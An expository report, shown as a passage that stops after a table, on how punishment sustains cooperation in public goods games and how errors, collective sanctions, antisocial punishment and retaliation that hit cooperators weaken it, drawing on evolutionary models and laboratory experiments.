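# When punishment falls on cooperators: errors, collective sanctions, antisocial punishment and retaliation in the evolution of cooperation

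## How punishment supports cooperation, and how it comes to hit cooperators

Cooperation, in economics and evolutionary biology, means accepting a loss so that others benefit. It is hard to sustain in groups because members who leave the work to others still share in the result. Punishment is one of the main explanations for how cooperation survives. People fine, shun or attack those who do not contribute, and the threat keeps the rest contributing. But real punishment also falls on people who did contribute, which can weaken or even reverse the threat's effect.

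Researchers usually study the problem with the public goods game. Each of n players chooses whether to pay an amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than n, and shares the result equally among all the players, whether they paid or not. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who take part without paying are called defectors, or free-riders.

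Take five players, a contribution of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5. One player's 20 turns into 30, which splits five ways, so the contributor gets back 6 of the 20 paid in and the other four collect 6 each for nothing. What a player earns in the round depends on how many of the other four contribute:

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −14 | −8 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
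| Payoff from withholding | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

In every column, a player earns 14 more by withholding than by contributing. This difference is the gain from free-riding, g = c(1 − r/n). *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) describes the same quantity as the net cost of contributing. Yet each player earns c(r − 1) = 10 if all five contribute and nothing if all five withhold.

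### Fines and fees

A fine can remove the gain from withholding. Suppose an authority takes 15 from anyone who withholds. A lone defector among four cooperators then ends the round with 24 − 15 = 9, one less than the 10 from contributing. Contributing also earns more in every other column, because the fine, β, exceeds g. The same is true for any β > g, as long as every defector pays the fine and no cooperator does.

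Institutional punishment comes from a common fund, an authority or a fixed rule. Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish?*, gives fare-dodging, tax evasion and draft-dodging as offences that modern societies punish this way. In what theorists call pool punishment, the players themselves commit money in advance to a fund for punishment. In peer punishment, group members punish one another at their own expense. The 1999 working-paper version of Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* opens with an example from the American petrol queues of 1979, where motorists fought with drivers who pushed in and somebody shot one of them dead.

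If four group members each fine a lone defector 15, the defector loses 60, and any fine above 3.5 each would be enough to outweigh the defector's gain of 14. But each punisher also pays a fee, γ, for every fine and recovers nothing, because in the standard game the fine goes back to the experimenter. A player who cares only about money will therefore never punish. If everyone is like that, and everyone knows it, nobody expects to be fined and so nobody contributes.

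### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested that prediction on 112 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per period. Every token contributed to the common project paid each member 0.4 tokens, so r = 1.6. The students played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied by session. In the punishment periods, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to anyone in the group. Each point cut the target's income for that period by 10 percent. The punisher paid 1 token for a single point and 30 for ten.

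In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the final period was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without. When the groups changed at random every period, the figures were 12.3 and 1.9. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. Players mostly punished low contributors, as theory requires. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to take away about two-thirds of the period's income.

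According to the working paper, groups earned roughly 40 percent less with punishment than without it in the first period. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth period on, and about 20 percent more by the last period. Reshuffled groups needed nine periods to get ahead.

A second experiment, published by Fehr and Gächter in 2002, removed the remaining selfish motive for punishing. As Sigmund recounts it, the players went through six rounds without punishment and six with it, and no two of them ever met twice, so if a punisher reformed a defector, only other players would benefit. Players still punished, and contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it, although average income was usually lower in the punishment rounds. Much of the later optimism about punishment goes back to these two studies, which suggested that ordinary people will pay to enforce cooperation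 even when they have no court to back them and no reputation to protect.

How the fines worked is less certain. Fehr and Gächter counted 125 sanctions in the fixed groups against players who had held something back, and in 89 percent of these cases the target gave more in the next period. In *Punishment*, a review of the evidence, Raihani and Bshary (2019) object that such counts do not separate the effect of the fine from conditional cooperation, the tendency to give more when others give more. In two-player studies that did separate them, the fine had no additional effect on defectors. The objection is a good one for responses to individual fines, but it is much weaker against the comparison between the two conditions, in which the same students behaved very differently within a single session. The possibility of being fined may matter more than the fines themselves.

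### How evolutionary models work

The experiments start from people's existing readiness to punish. Theorists use evolutionary models to study how this habit could have spread even though punishers give up some of their own payoff, and what might eliminate it.

A model of this kind starts with a population in which everyone follows a fixed strategy, such as "contribute, and never punish". Groups form, play the game and collect payoffs. Strategies that earn more than the average then become more common, either because their bearers leave more offspring or because other people copy whoever is doing well. The replicator dynamics express this in one equation:

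dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy that earns 10 when the average is 4 grows, but its growth slows as it takes over and pulls the average up towards its own payoff. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero however much it would earn, so modellers add mutation, an occasional random switch to another strategy. A strategy can invade if a few newcomers who use it earn more than the residents. A population is stable if newcomers using any other strategy earn less than the residents and disappear.

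The equation applies to very large, well-mixed populations, in which anyone may meet anyone. For small populations, theorists often use the Moran process, which *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes alongside the equation. One individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The shares of two strategies with equal payoffs can therefore drift up and down by chance.

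Punishers in the five-player game contribute 20 and fine every defector in their group 15, at a fee of 5 per target. A single punisher among four defectors contributes 20, gets 6 back from the pot and pays 20 in fees, ending on −34. The four defectors in that group also lose, but nearly all the other defectors in the population never meet a punisher and earn 0, so punishers cannot invade. In a population of punishers, a lone defector collects 24 from the pot and pays 60 in fines, ending on −36, while punishers in groups without a defector earn 10, so defectors cannot invade either.

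The tipping point follows from Sasaki and Uchida's payoff formulas. If a share z of the population punishes and the rest defect, a defector meets 4z punishers on average and earns (6 − 15) × 4z. A punisher earns 6 × 4z − 14 − 5 × 4(1 − z). These payoffs are equal at z = 0.425, so punishers take over if they start above 42.5 percent of the population and die out if they start below it. A larger fine or a smaller fee lowers this threshold, but no finite fine reduces it to zero.

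Second-order free-riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, can undermine even a population of punishers. When there are no defectors, the two types earn the same, so nothing stops the second-order free-riders from spreading. Whenever a mutant defector appears, each punisher in its group loses 5 by punishing it, while second-order free-riders avoid that loss. Punishers become slightly rarer each time, until too few remain to deter defectors, who then take over. An obvious remedy is to punish second-order free-riders too, but that means punishing people who contributed.

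Another remedy is to make the game voluntary. Theorists add a loner, who stays out for a fixed payoff that is more than players earn when everyone defects and less than they earn when everyone cooperates. Once defectors have taken over, loners earn more than defectors and replace them, and cooperators and punishers can then spread again. The population moves in cycles, but in the model that García and Traulsen review, punishers are the most common type in the long run.

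### Four ways to punish a cooperator

Let h, the hit rate, be the probability that a defector is punished, and let f, the false-positive rate, be the probability that a cooperator is punished. The models above set f to zero, so only defectors are fined. When f is above zero, the incentive that punishment gives to cooperate depends on how far h exceeds f, because a player who may be fined either way has less reason to cooperate. This report calls sanctions that fall on cooperators "collateral punishment", though this is not an established technical term. Collateral punishment can arise in several ways.

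The simplest way for punishment to hit a cooperator is by mistake. The punisher may misread what the cooperator did, as when a ticket inspector fines a passenger who paid but whose ticket failed to print. Or the punisher may judge the behaviour correctly but punish the wrong person.

A sanction can also target a whole group, as when a teacher keeps the class in after school because one pupil broke a window and nobody will say who. The teacher knows that most of the class is innocent but cannot, or does not care to, identify the culprit, and so punishes everyone.

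Some people punish cooperators on purpose. Workers on a shared job may shun the colleague who works hardest, because that colleague makes everyone else look slow. Economists call this antisocial punishment, and the punishers usually contributed less than the target or did not take part in the shared work at all.

Punishment can also provoke retaliation, or counter-punishment. For example, a resident who tells a neighbour off for dumping rubbish in the shared yard may find a flat tyre the next morning. The risk is greatest for cooperators who punish, so it effectively adds to the fee γ by an amount they cannot know in advance.

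Fehr and Gächter's experiment ruled out most of these routes. Players saw every contribution accurately, assigned punishment points to individuals, and never learned who had punished them. The program also shuffled the order in which the other members appeared, so that players could not track one another from period to period. Players who had contributed more than the average still received some points. In a footnote, Fehr and Gächter draw five possible reasons from a questionnaire they gave out afterwards. Some points may have been mistakes, which could only show up as punishment because the game offered no way to reward. Very generous players may have found even above-average contributions too small. Others may have wanted to finish ahead, and some free-riders may have punished cooperators because they expected cooperators to punish them. Finally, in what Fehr and Gächter call blind revenge,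 players who had lost income in one period may have guessed that cooperators were responsible and punished cooperators in the next, quite possibly the wrong ones.

The early models did not allow punishment to fall on cooperators. In a typical version, which Sasaki and Uchida use as their benchmark, there are three types of player. Only one type can punish, and it always contributes, always recognises defectors and never fines anyone else. Defectors cannot fine cooperators or retaliate. Raihani and Bshary note that many models tie punishing to cooperating in this way, and they cite a one-shot public goods game in which free-riders punished just as much as cooperators did. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, similarly object that most modellers exclude antisocial strategies from the start because they look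 paradoxical. In their later paper, they explain that this exclusion matters even though costly punishment of contributors should do badly and stay rare, because a rare strategy can still determine which common strategy takes over next.

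## How wrongful sanctions weaken the incentive to cooperate

With a hit rate of h and a false-positive rate of f, a defector loses hβ to fines on average and a cooperator loses fβ, but the defector also saves g. A player who cares only about average earnings therefore does better by cooperating when

(h − f)β > g

In the five-player game, where g is 14, a fine of 15 was enough as long as the authority made no mistakes. If the authority misses one defector in ten and fines one cooperator in ten, a defector pays an average of 13.5 in fines and a cooperator pays 1.5. The difference of 12 is less than 14, so every player earns more by defecting. If all five defect, each loses 13.5 on average. Each would have earned 10 under a perfect authority and nothing without an authority.

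Economists who study law enforcement use the same condition, with an offender in place of the defector. They usually call punishing an innocent person a type I error and acquitting a guilty one a type II error, though some authors swap the labels. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit Ivan Png with stressing in 1986 that both errors reduce deterrence. In their version, a person offends if the gain exceeds p(1 − ε_A − ε_C) times the fine, where p is the probability that the authorities detect the person, and ε_A and ε_C are the probabilities that a court then wrongly acquits or wrongly convicts. The hit rate h is p(1 − ε_A) and the false-positive rate f is pε_C, so the threshold is again (h − f)β.

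Fining a cooperator by mistake weakens the incentive to cooperate as much as failing to fine a defector. If f, the probability that a cooperator is fined, rises from 0 to 0.1, the expected payoff from cooperating falls by a tenth of the fine. If h, the probability that a defector is fined, falls from 1 to 0.9, the expected payoff from defecting rises by the same amount.

When cooperators are fined as often as defectors (f = h), the fine does not deter defection, whatever its size. When cooperators are fined more often than defectors (f > h), a larger fine makes defecting more attractive.

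The condition also settles which strategy spreads in an evolutionary model. If x is the share of cooperators in a large, well-mixed population, the replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(h − f)β − g]

The bracket does not depend on x, so under an authority of this kind cooperators spread if the bracket is positive and die out if it is negative, whatever their starting share. Peer punishers in the earlier example, by contrast, needed to start above 42.5 percent of the population.

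### The cost of fining cooperators

Once everyone cooperates, the authority has no defectors to miss, so a low hit rate costs the group nothing directly. Wrongful fines continue, and each member loses fβ per round on average. The fine must be at least g/(h − f) to keep people cooperating, so the smallest loss that a cooperative group can get away with is

f × g/(h − f) = g/(h/f − 1)

The group should compare this with the gain from full cooperation, (r − 1)c, which is 10 in the five-player game.

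| Hit rate h | False-positive rate f | Smallest sufficient fine | Average loss per cooperator | Left of the gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 17.5 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 29.2 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 70 | 28 | −18 |

With h = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the fine makes everyone contribute, but each member ends up 18 worse off than in a group with no authority and no cooperation. Defecting would not help, because a lone defector would earn 24 from the game and lose 42 in expected fines, which also comes to −18. Any fine above 70 makes defecting strictly worse. Cooperators then earn more than defectors, so evolution would not lead the population out of this situation, although both would be better off without the fines.

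The group breaks even when h/f = 1 + g/[(r − 1)c], so in this game the authority must be at least 2.4 times as likely to fine a defector as a cooperator. The size of the contribution cancels out, but the ratio depends heavily on the multiplier. If r is 3 instead of 1.5, cooperation is worth much more, and a ratio of 1.2 is enough.

Only the ratio of h to f affects the loss. An authority that checks a tenth as many people, with h = 0.09 and f = 0.01, needs a fine of 175, but each cooperator still loses 1.75 on average. Gary Becker argued similarly in 1968 that the state can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. In practice, the offender's wealth limits the fine. If nobody can pay more than 20, fines can deter defection in the five-player group only if h − f is above 0.7.

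An authority can often punish fewer innocent people by demanding stronger evidence, but it then lets more guilty ones go. The two middle rows of the table can represent a lax and a strict standard of evidence. The lax standard, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, has the larger gap between h and f and so needs the smaller fine, but cooperators lose nearly seven times as much under it. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* extends Polinsky and Shavell's model. It finds that if convictions are costly and the guilty are more likely to be convicted than the innocent, it is always efficient to minimise wrongful convictions, but it may be best to tolerate more wrongful acquittals than necessary.

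### What the formula leaves out

The loss formula assumes that nobody receives the fine, as in the standard experiment. Polinsky and Shavell treat fines as transfers of money, which in themselves cost society nothing. If the authority returned all the money to the group, the average loss at full cooperation would be zero, although wrongly fined cooperators would still pay. Prison sentences harm the prisoner greatly and raise no money to return to the group.

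Enforcement also costs money, since inspectors need wages and better evidence takes time to collect. These costs add to the loss from wrongful fines. A group may sensibly spend more on accuracy to fine fewer cooperators.

Because of risk aversion, a cooperator who faces a 40 percent chance of losing 70 would probably pay more than the expected loss of 28 to avoid that risk. Polinsky and Shavell note that when people are risk-averse, the possibility of mistakes generally lowers the optimal sanction. But the same mistakes also mean that the authority needs a larger sanction to deter anyone.

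People may also refuse to take part. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions discourage useful activities, since staying away is the simplest way to avoid a wrongful fine. In a voluntary public goods game, a loner with a fixed payoff of 7 would join the group in the first row of the table, where cooperators keep 8.25, but not the group in the second, where they keep 6. Those who do take part may become overcautious. For example, a factory owner who fears a mistaken pollution fine may install more filters than the law requires. Wrongful sanctions then increase effort, which a model with a fixed f cannot capture.

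The Copenhagen law and economics professor Henrik Lando disputes part of the basic condition. Someone who decides not to rob a bank cannot go to prison for that robbery, because it never happens. They might still go to prison for someone else's crime, but robbing the bank would not remove that risk, so the risk is no reason to rob it. Mistakes of this kind raise h and f equally, so the difference between them does not change. The ticket inspector's mistake is different, because a passenger who pays and still gets a fine has lost the protection that paying should have given. Lando's argument is sound but incomplete, because punishing the wrong person often means that the culprit goes free, which lowers h.

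People's beliefs about the errors may matter as much as the errors themselves. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) mentions Isaac Ehrlich's argument that a wrongful conviction can even strengthen deterrence if onlookers assume the convict was guilty, because they then overestimate h. This works only while the mistake stays hidden, and it doesn't work on the convict, who knows the conviction was wrong.

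### Errors in a public goods experiment

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested the theory on 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five. Each player received W = 20 points and could contribute any whole number of them. Every point contributed gave each group member m = 0.3 points. The stakes were the same as in the five-player game above, except that players could also contribute part of their points.

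After five periods without sanctions, the computer began to fine players a fraction s of every point they kept. For some students s was 0.8 and for others 0.6, so a player who kept everything was fined 16 or 12 points. Free-riding gained a player 14 points, so only the higher fine should deter a selfish player.

Next the experimenters introduced errors with probability p, which was either 0.25 or 0.5. When a type I error occurred, the player paid the full fine of sW regardless of the contribution. When a type II error occurred, the player paid nothing regardless of the contribution. If a is the player's own contribution and A is the total from the other four, the expected payoffs are:

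With type I errors: (1 − s)W + [m + (1 − p)s − 1]a + mA

With type II errors: [1 − (1 − p)s]W + [m + (1 − p)s − 1]a + mA

The term in square brackets in front of a is the reward for contributing one more point, and it is the same in both equations. With s = 0.8, it is positive only if p is below 12.5 percent. Both error rates in the experiment were higher than that, so a selfish player who contributed everything under the error-free fine should have contributed nothing once errors became possible. With s = 0.6, the term is negative even when p is zero, so a selfish player should never have contributed.

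Under the error-free fine of 0.8, average contributions rose from 24 percent of the endowment to 86 percent. The lower fine roughly doubled contributions, even though it was too small to make contributing profitable. But it left the players poorer, because they paid more in fines than they gained from the extra cooperation.

Errors reduced contributions by 23 to 42 percent, depending on the fine and the error rate, and the drop was statistically significant for both types of error at both fines. But contributions did not collapse under the 0.8 fine, as they should have if players were selfish, and they fell under the 0.6 fine, where selfish players had no reason to contribute even without errors. Students seem to have responded to the size of the reward for contributing, not only to whether it was positive. A player who is half-inclined to cooperate may do so when it costs 10 cents on the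 dollar but refuse when it costs 40.

The errors always came after the error-free round, and no comparison group played a second error-free round, so some of the fall could be the usual decline in contributions when public goods games are repeated. Markussen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be large. It does not affect their comparison between the two errors, because each student chose a contribution for both, in random order and without learning the result in between.

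In that comparison, the two errors had almost the same effect, except that when both the fine and the error rate were high, students contributed 1.7 points more under type II errors than under type I. Markussen and colleagues conclude that the effects are symmetric. That is a fair summary of the averages, but their regressions hint at an asymmetry. Type I errors reduced contributions significantly more when the fine was high than when it was low, while the corresponding estimate for type II errors was small and not significant.

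Average earnings with faulty fines were also lower than in the first period of the experiment, before any sanctions existed, in every combination except type II errors with the high fine and the high error rate. This is a demanding comparison, since contributions without sanctions were highest in that first period. Still, with the high fine and a 50 percent type I error rate, a full contributor loses on average 8 of the 10 points that full cooperation brings.

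### What people will pay to avoid each error

When contributions are equal, players earn psW more under type II errors than under type I errors, because the authority collects fewer fines. A player who cares only about money should therefore be willing to pay up to psW to face type II errors rather than type I errors. If people find it especially wrong to punish the innocent, they should be willing to pay more.

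Markussen and colleagues measured this preference by assigning each group to one type of error and asking its members how much they would pay to switch to the other. Members could offer between −20 and 20, where a negative offer meant they wanted compensation. The computer then drew a random price, and the group switched at that price if its median member had offered more. Members could not gain by misstating their preference, because their offers affected whether the group switched but not the price. The method gives only a net price for swapping one error for the other, so it doesn't show how much members would pay to avoid each error separately.

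| Fine rate s | Error probability p | psW | Average price to face type II instead of type I errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 5.5 |

Students clearly preferred that the guilty go free. They offered about as much as the money was worth at the low error rate, and less than that at the high error rate. Yet in a questionnaire, 58 percent of the answers rated a fine on a full contributor as unfair or very unfair, compared with 45 percent for letting a free-rider off. Markussen and colleagues find no sign that this moral difference raised the price students offered. Confused students may have chosen prices closer to zero, the middle of the scale, which could hide a moral premium. Among the students who did best on a short reasoning test, average prices did not differ significantly from psW in any of the four cases,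 so confusion probably explains some of the shortfall at the high error rate.

Contributions were 1.3 points higher under type I errors and 0.8 points lower under type II errors when groups arrived at the error type through this procedure than when it was imposed. The effect is small, and for type II errors it is barely distinguishable from chance. Perhaps when a group pays for type II errors, its members suspect that the group plans to free-ride.

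### Is punishing the innocent worse for deterrence?

Rizzolli and Stanca give three reasons why type I errors might do more damage than the basic condition implies. One is risk aversion. Most people value an extra €10 more when they have little than when they have a lot. An innocent person who is fined has not gained from an offence, while a guilty person who is acquitted has, so losing €10 matters more to the innocent person than keeping €10 does to the guilty one.

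Another is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people judge outcomes against what they started with, a wrongful fine is a loss, while an undeserved escape is only a smaller gain forgone by the authority. Markussen and colleagues caution that the prediction depends on which starting point people use, which is hard to know in a game where even a player who contributes nothing may pay a fine.

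The remaining reason is what lawyers call the expressive role of law. Many people obey rules because they think it right, and they learn what is right partly from the law. A thief's escape leaves the rule against theft in place, but obeying it begins to look pointless when an honest person is fined for theft.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these ideas by pairing students at the University of Milan–Bicocca and letting each decide whether to steal €10 from a partner. The fine was also €10. In their first study, 48 students faced every version of the game. Without errors, 29.2 percent stole. That rose to 81.3 percent when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5 percent when half of the honest players had to pay it. In the second study, 144 new students made one decision each, and the gap between the two kinds of error was wider, with 75.0 percent stealing when thieves could escape the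 fine and 91.7 percent when honest players could be fined.

The second study also varied how much money the students started with, which made it possible to separate risk aversion from the other explanations. In all four versions, stealing raised a player's expected income by €5.

| Starting money | Possible error (50 percent) | Income if honest | Income if stealing | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
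| €10 | Type II | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| €20 | Type I | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |
| €10 | Type I | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| €0 | Type II | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |

Theft depended on the amounts at stake and hardly at all on the type of error. Students stole more when honesty could leave them with nothing, either because the authority might wrongly fine them or because they had started with nothing. This fits risk aversion. If loss aversion or the expressive role of law mattered, students should have stolen more under type I errors even when the possible incomes were the same, but they did not. With about 36 students in each version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and even the main gap, between 75.0 and 91.7 percent, is a difference of six students.

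The disagreement with the Copenhagen experiment is therefore smaller than it first appears. In both experiments, each error did substantial harm, and neither gave evidence of a moral effect beyond the money. Small stakes may explain the remaining difference, since a wrongful fine in Copenhagen cost at most 16 kroner, a little over €2, and few people are very cautious about sums of that size. The format may also have mattered. The Copenhagen students, like those in the first Milan study, made choices under both errors, and people who do that may try to be consistent. A clear gap between the effects of the two errors appeared only when different students faced each one.

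A later experiment complicates the expressive argument. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, compared lenient procedures, which convict few innocent people, with severe ones, which convict more of both the innocent and the guilty. Some convicted students paid a fine. Others had to repeat a tedious task, moving 96 sliders to the exact middle of their lines on a screen. Each fine equalled the amount the student had been willing to pay to avoid the task, so the two punishments should have been equally unpleasant.

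The fewest students stole when the procedure was severe and the punishment was the task. But those who did steal took more, so the total amount stolen hardly differed between the versions. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that a severe procedure expresses stronger condemnation, since it shows that the authority will risk punishing innocent people to catch thieves. Rizzolli and Stanca argue almost the reverse, that wrongful punishment undermines the rule. Both could be true in different settings, so the expressive effect is of little use for prediction until someone measures what people infer from a wrongful punishment.

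## Peers and authorities who punish on faulty information

An automatic fine applies to everyone the authority records as a free-rider, however doubtful the record. Human punishers who doubt their information may hold back, fine less, or punish as if it were sound. The hit rate h and the false-positive rate f therefore depend on their choices as well as on the quality of the evidence.

### A one-in-ten error over 50 rounds

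Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how much a small error matters when the same people can punish each other repeatedly over a long period. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each round, every player received 20 points and contributed all or none of them. A contribution gave each member of the group 10 points, so a player gained 10 by free-riding. Each member earned 30 if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

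In half of the conditions, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the public record as "no contribution". Players who had kept their points were always recorded correctly, so an error could only make a contributor look like a non-contributor. All the players knew these odds. They learned their true earnings only at the end, so they could not use them to work out who had really contributed.

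Some groups could not punish. In the others, each player could spend up to five points punishing each of the other two. Regular punishment took 3 points from the target for every point spent, and strong punishment took 6.

| Records | Punishment | Average contribution | Points spent on punishment | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
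| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| 10% errors | None | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| 10% errors | Regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| 10% errors | Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

Players earned more under harsher punishment when records were accurate. With faulty records, they earned less under regular punishment than under none, and most under strong punishment. Regular punishment raised contributions enough to add 2.8 points to average earnings, but fines and fees took away 5.8. Strong punishment added 6 points through higher contributions and took away about 4.6.

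Whether the drop from 22.02 to 19.10 is significant, as the abstract describes it, depends on the test. A rank-sum test, which orders the groups by earnings and treats each group as one observation, gives p = 0.319, so the gap could easily arise by chance. The abstract's claim rests on a regression across all players and rounds, in which the drop is significant at the 5 percent level. The rank-sum test ignores how far apart the groups' earnings are, so a few groups with very low earnings may explain why the two tests disagree. The evidence for the rise from 19.10 to 23.48 is stronger, with p = 0.033 in the rank-sum test. It is therefore safer to conclude that regular punishment did not help than that it did harm.

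Punishment would probably not have raised earnings even if the experiment had run longer, because earnings had levelled off by the second half. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, which had accurate information, soon earned more with punishment than without it.

In theory, an error of this size is minor. If every no-contribution record brought a fine, h would be 1 and f would be 0.1, so a fine of 11.1 points would be enough to deter free-riding. Each round, cooperators would lose 1.1 points of their 10-point gain to wrongful fines and about 0.4 to fees at the regular price.

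Real punishers were much less systematic. Under regular punishment, players lost an average of 6.7 points when their record showed no contribution and 1.2 when it showed a contribution. Contributors were correctly recorded as contributing 90 percent of the time, so contributing saved a player about 5 points in fines, half of what a player gained by free-riding. Under strong punishment, it saved about 7.6 points. These averages probably understate the threat of punishment in cooperative groups, because most no-contribution records came from groups where cooperation had already failed.

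Players also spent more than twice as much on regular punishment when there were errors in their information, 1.45 points per player per round instead of 0.64. The errors lowered average earnings by 4.6 points. About 3.2 points of that loss came from the extra fines and fees, and the rest came from lower contributions.

### How players reacted to punishment

Ambrus and Greiner put part of the blame on punishment discouraging contributors. Under regular punishment, each point spent punishing a defector raised that player's chance of contributing in the next round by about 4 percentage points, while each point spent punishing a contributor lowered the contributor's chance by about 10. Under strong punishment, the effect on defectors doubled and the effect on contributors fell to about zero.

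The estimates do not support the further claim in their introduction that errors make defectors respond less to regular punishment. The difference is under 1 percentage point, which is smaller than its standard error, and they conclude in the results section that errors do not seem to affect either reaction. For contributors with a wrong record, each point of punishment lowered the chance of contributing again by about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for contributors whose record was correct. Presumably those with a wrong record understood that it had misled the others. Resentment over false records therefore explains less of the damage than the amount of punishment does.

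A bad record is weaker evidence of defection when more of the group cooperates. Suppose one contributor in ten is wrongly recorded as not contributing. If 50 players out of 100 contribute, the bad records belong to 50 players who kept their points and 5 who contributed, so about one accused player in eleven is innocent. If 90 contribute, 10 of the accused are defectors and 9 are innocent. If everyone contributes, every accused player is innocent, yet a group that stops punishing bad records gives its members a reason to defect.

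The groups that did best started and finished with full contributions. With accurate records, these groups never needed to punish anyone, but with faulty records and strong punishment, they kept punishing a little throughout. With faulty records and regular punishment, no group both started and finished with full contributions.

### Punishing despite doubt

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) varied how accurately players could see each other's contributions. They put 192 participants, nearly all students in Bonn, into fixed groups of four for ten periods. Players could contribute any whole number of tokens up to 20, and each token contributed paid every group member 0.4 tokens. They then saw a figure for each other member's contribution, which was accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time. A wrong figure was a random number between 0 and 20, so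 it could overstate a free-rider's contribution or understate a contributor's. Each observer's figure came from a separate draw. Punishing cost 1 token for every 3 taken from the target.

Grechenig and colleagues expected doubt to make people more reluctant to punish. In the table, an occasion is one player's chance to punish one other player. The last two columns give the share of the possible gains from cooperation that groups kept after paying for punishment.

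| Accuracy | Occasions with punishment | Tokens spent when punishing | Average contribution | Gains kept, periods 1–5 | Gains kept, periods 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 50%, no punishment possible | – | – | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

Players punished about twice as often when half of the figures were wrong as when all of them were right. They spent slightly less each time, but total punishment still rose. Groups with 50 percent accuracy would have earned significantly more if nobody had been able to punish.

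When information was 90 percent accurate, contributions hardly fell, but earnings stopped improving. In the second half, these groups kept 44 percent of the possible gains, compared with 69 percent for groups with perfect information. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.072), but it fits the Sydney result that a 10 percent error can cancel most of the benefit of punishment.

Some of the extra punishment results directly from the wrong figures. When the figure shown for a full contributor is wrong, it averages 9.5, so many generous players appear to have given much less than they did. Once Grechenig and colleagues account for how far each displayed contribution fell short of the punisher's own, the overall difference between the conditions disappears. But players also punished differently. At 50 percent accuracy, they reacted about a third as strongly to an apparent shortfall,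 and they punished small deviations more. They seem to have responded to doubt by punishing more mildly, when it would often have been better not to punish at all. Courts, by contrast, usually acquit when the evidence is weak and impose the normal sentence when they convict.

The experiment did not test why people punished on such poor evidence. They may simply have been angry, and punishing cost them little. Or they may have recognized that even a figure with 50 percent accuracy carries some information, but underestimated how much harm the mistakes would do. People who had contributed at least the group average cut their contribution by about half a token for each punishment point they received, and this reaction did not differ detectably between the levels of accuracy.

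Uncertainty about the punishment itself may cause similar damage. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) report in *The cost of noise* that random variation in punishment reduced gains by 45 percent compared with a control without it. Contributions fell and punishment increased, including punishment of people who had cooperated.

### Requiring several punishers to agree

If observers make independent mistakes, a group can protect cooperators by punishing someone only when several members want to. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) tested this with 252 participants in Utrecht. They played in new groups of six each round and contributed either all or none of 20 points. Each contribution gave every member 8 points, including the contributor, so a player gained 12 points by free-riding.

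In the noisy sessions, each observer had an independent 20 percent chance of mistaking a cooperator for a defector, or the reverse. A punisher paid 2 points to take 6 from the target. Under the individual rule, every punishment took effect. Under the other rules, punishment took effect, and punishers paid, only if at least two or at least three members chose the same target.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues calculated how many points defectors and cooperators should lose under each rule, depending on how many of the other five members punish anyone who looks like a defector.

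| Willing punishers | Punishers required | Average loss of a defector | Average loss of a cooperator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 22.3 |

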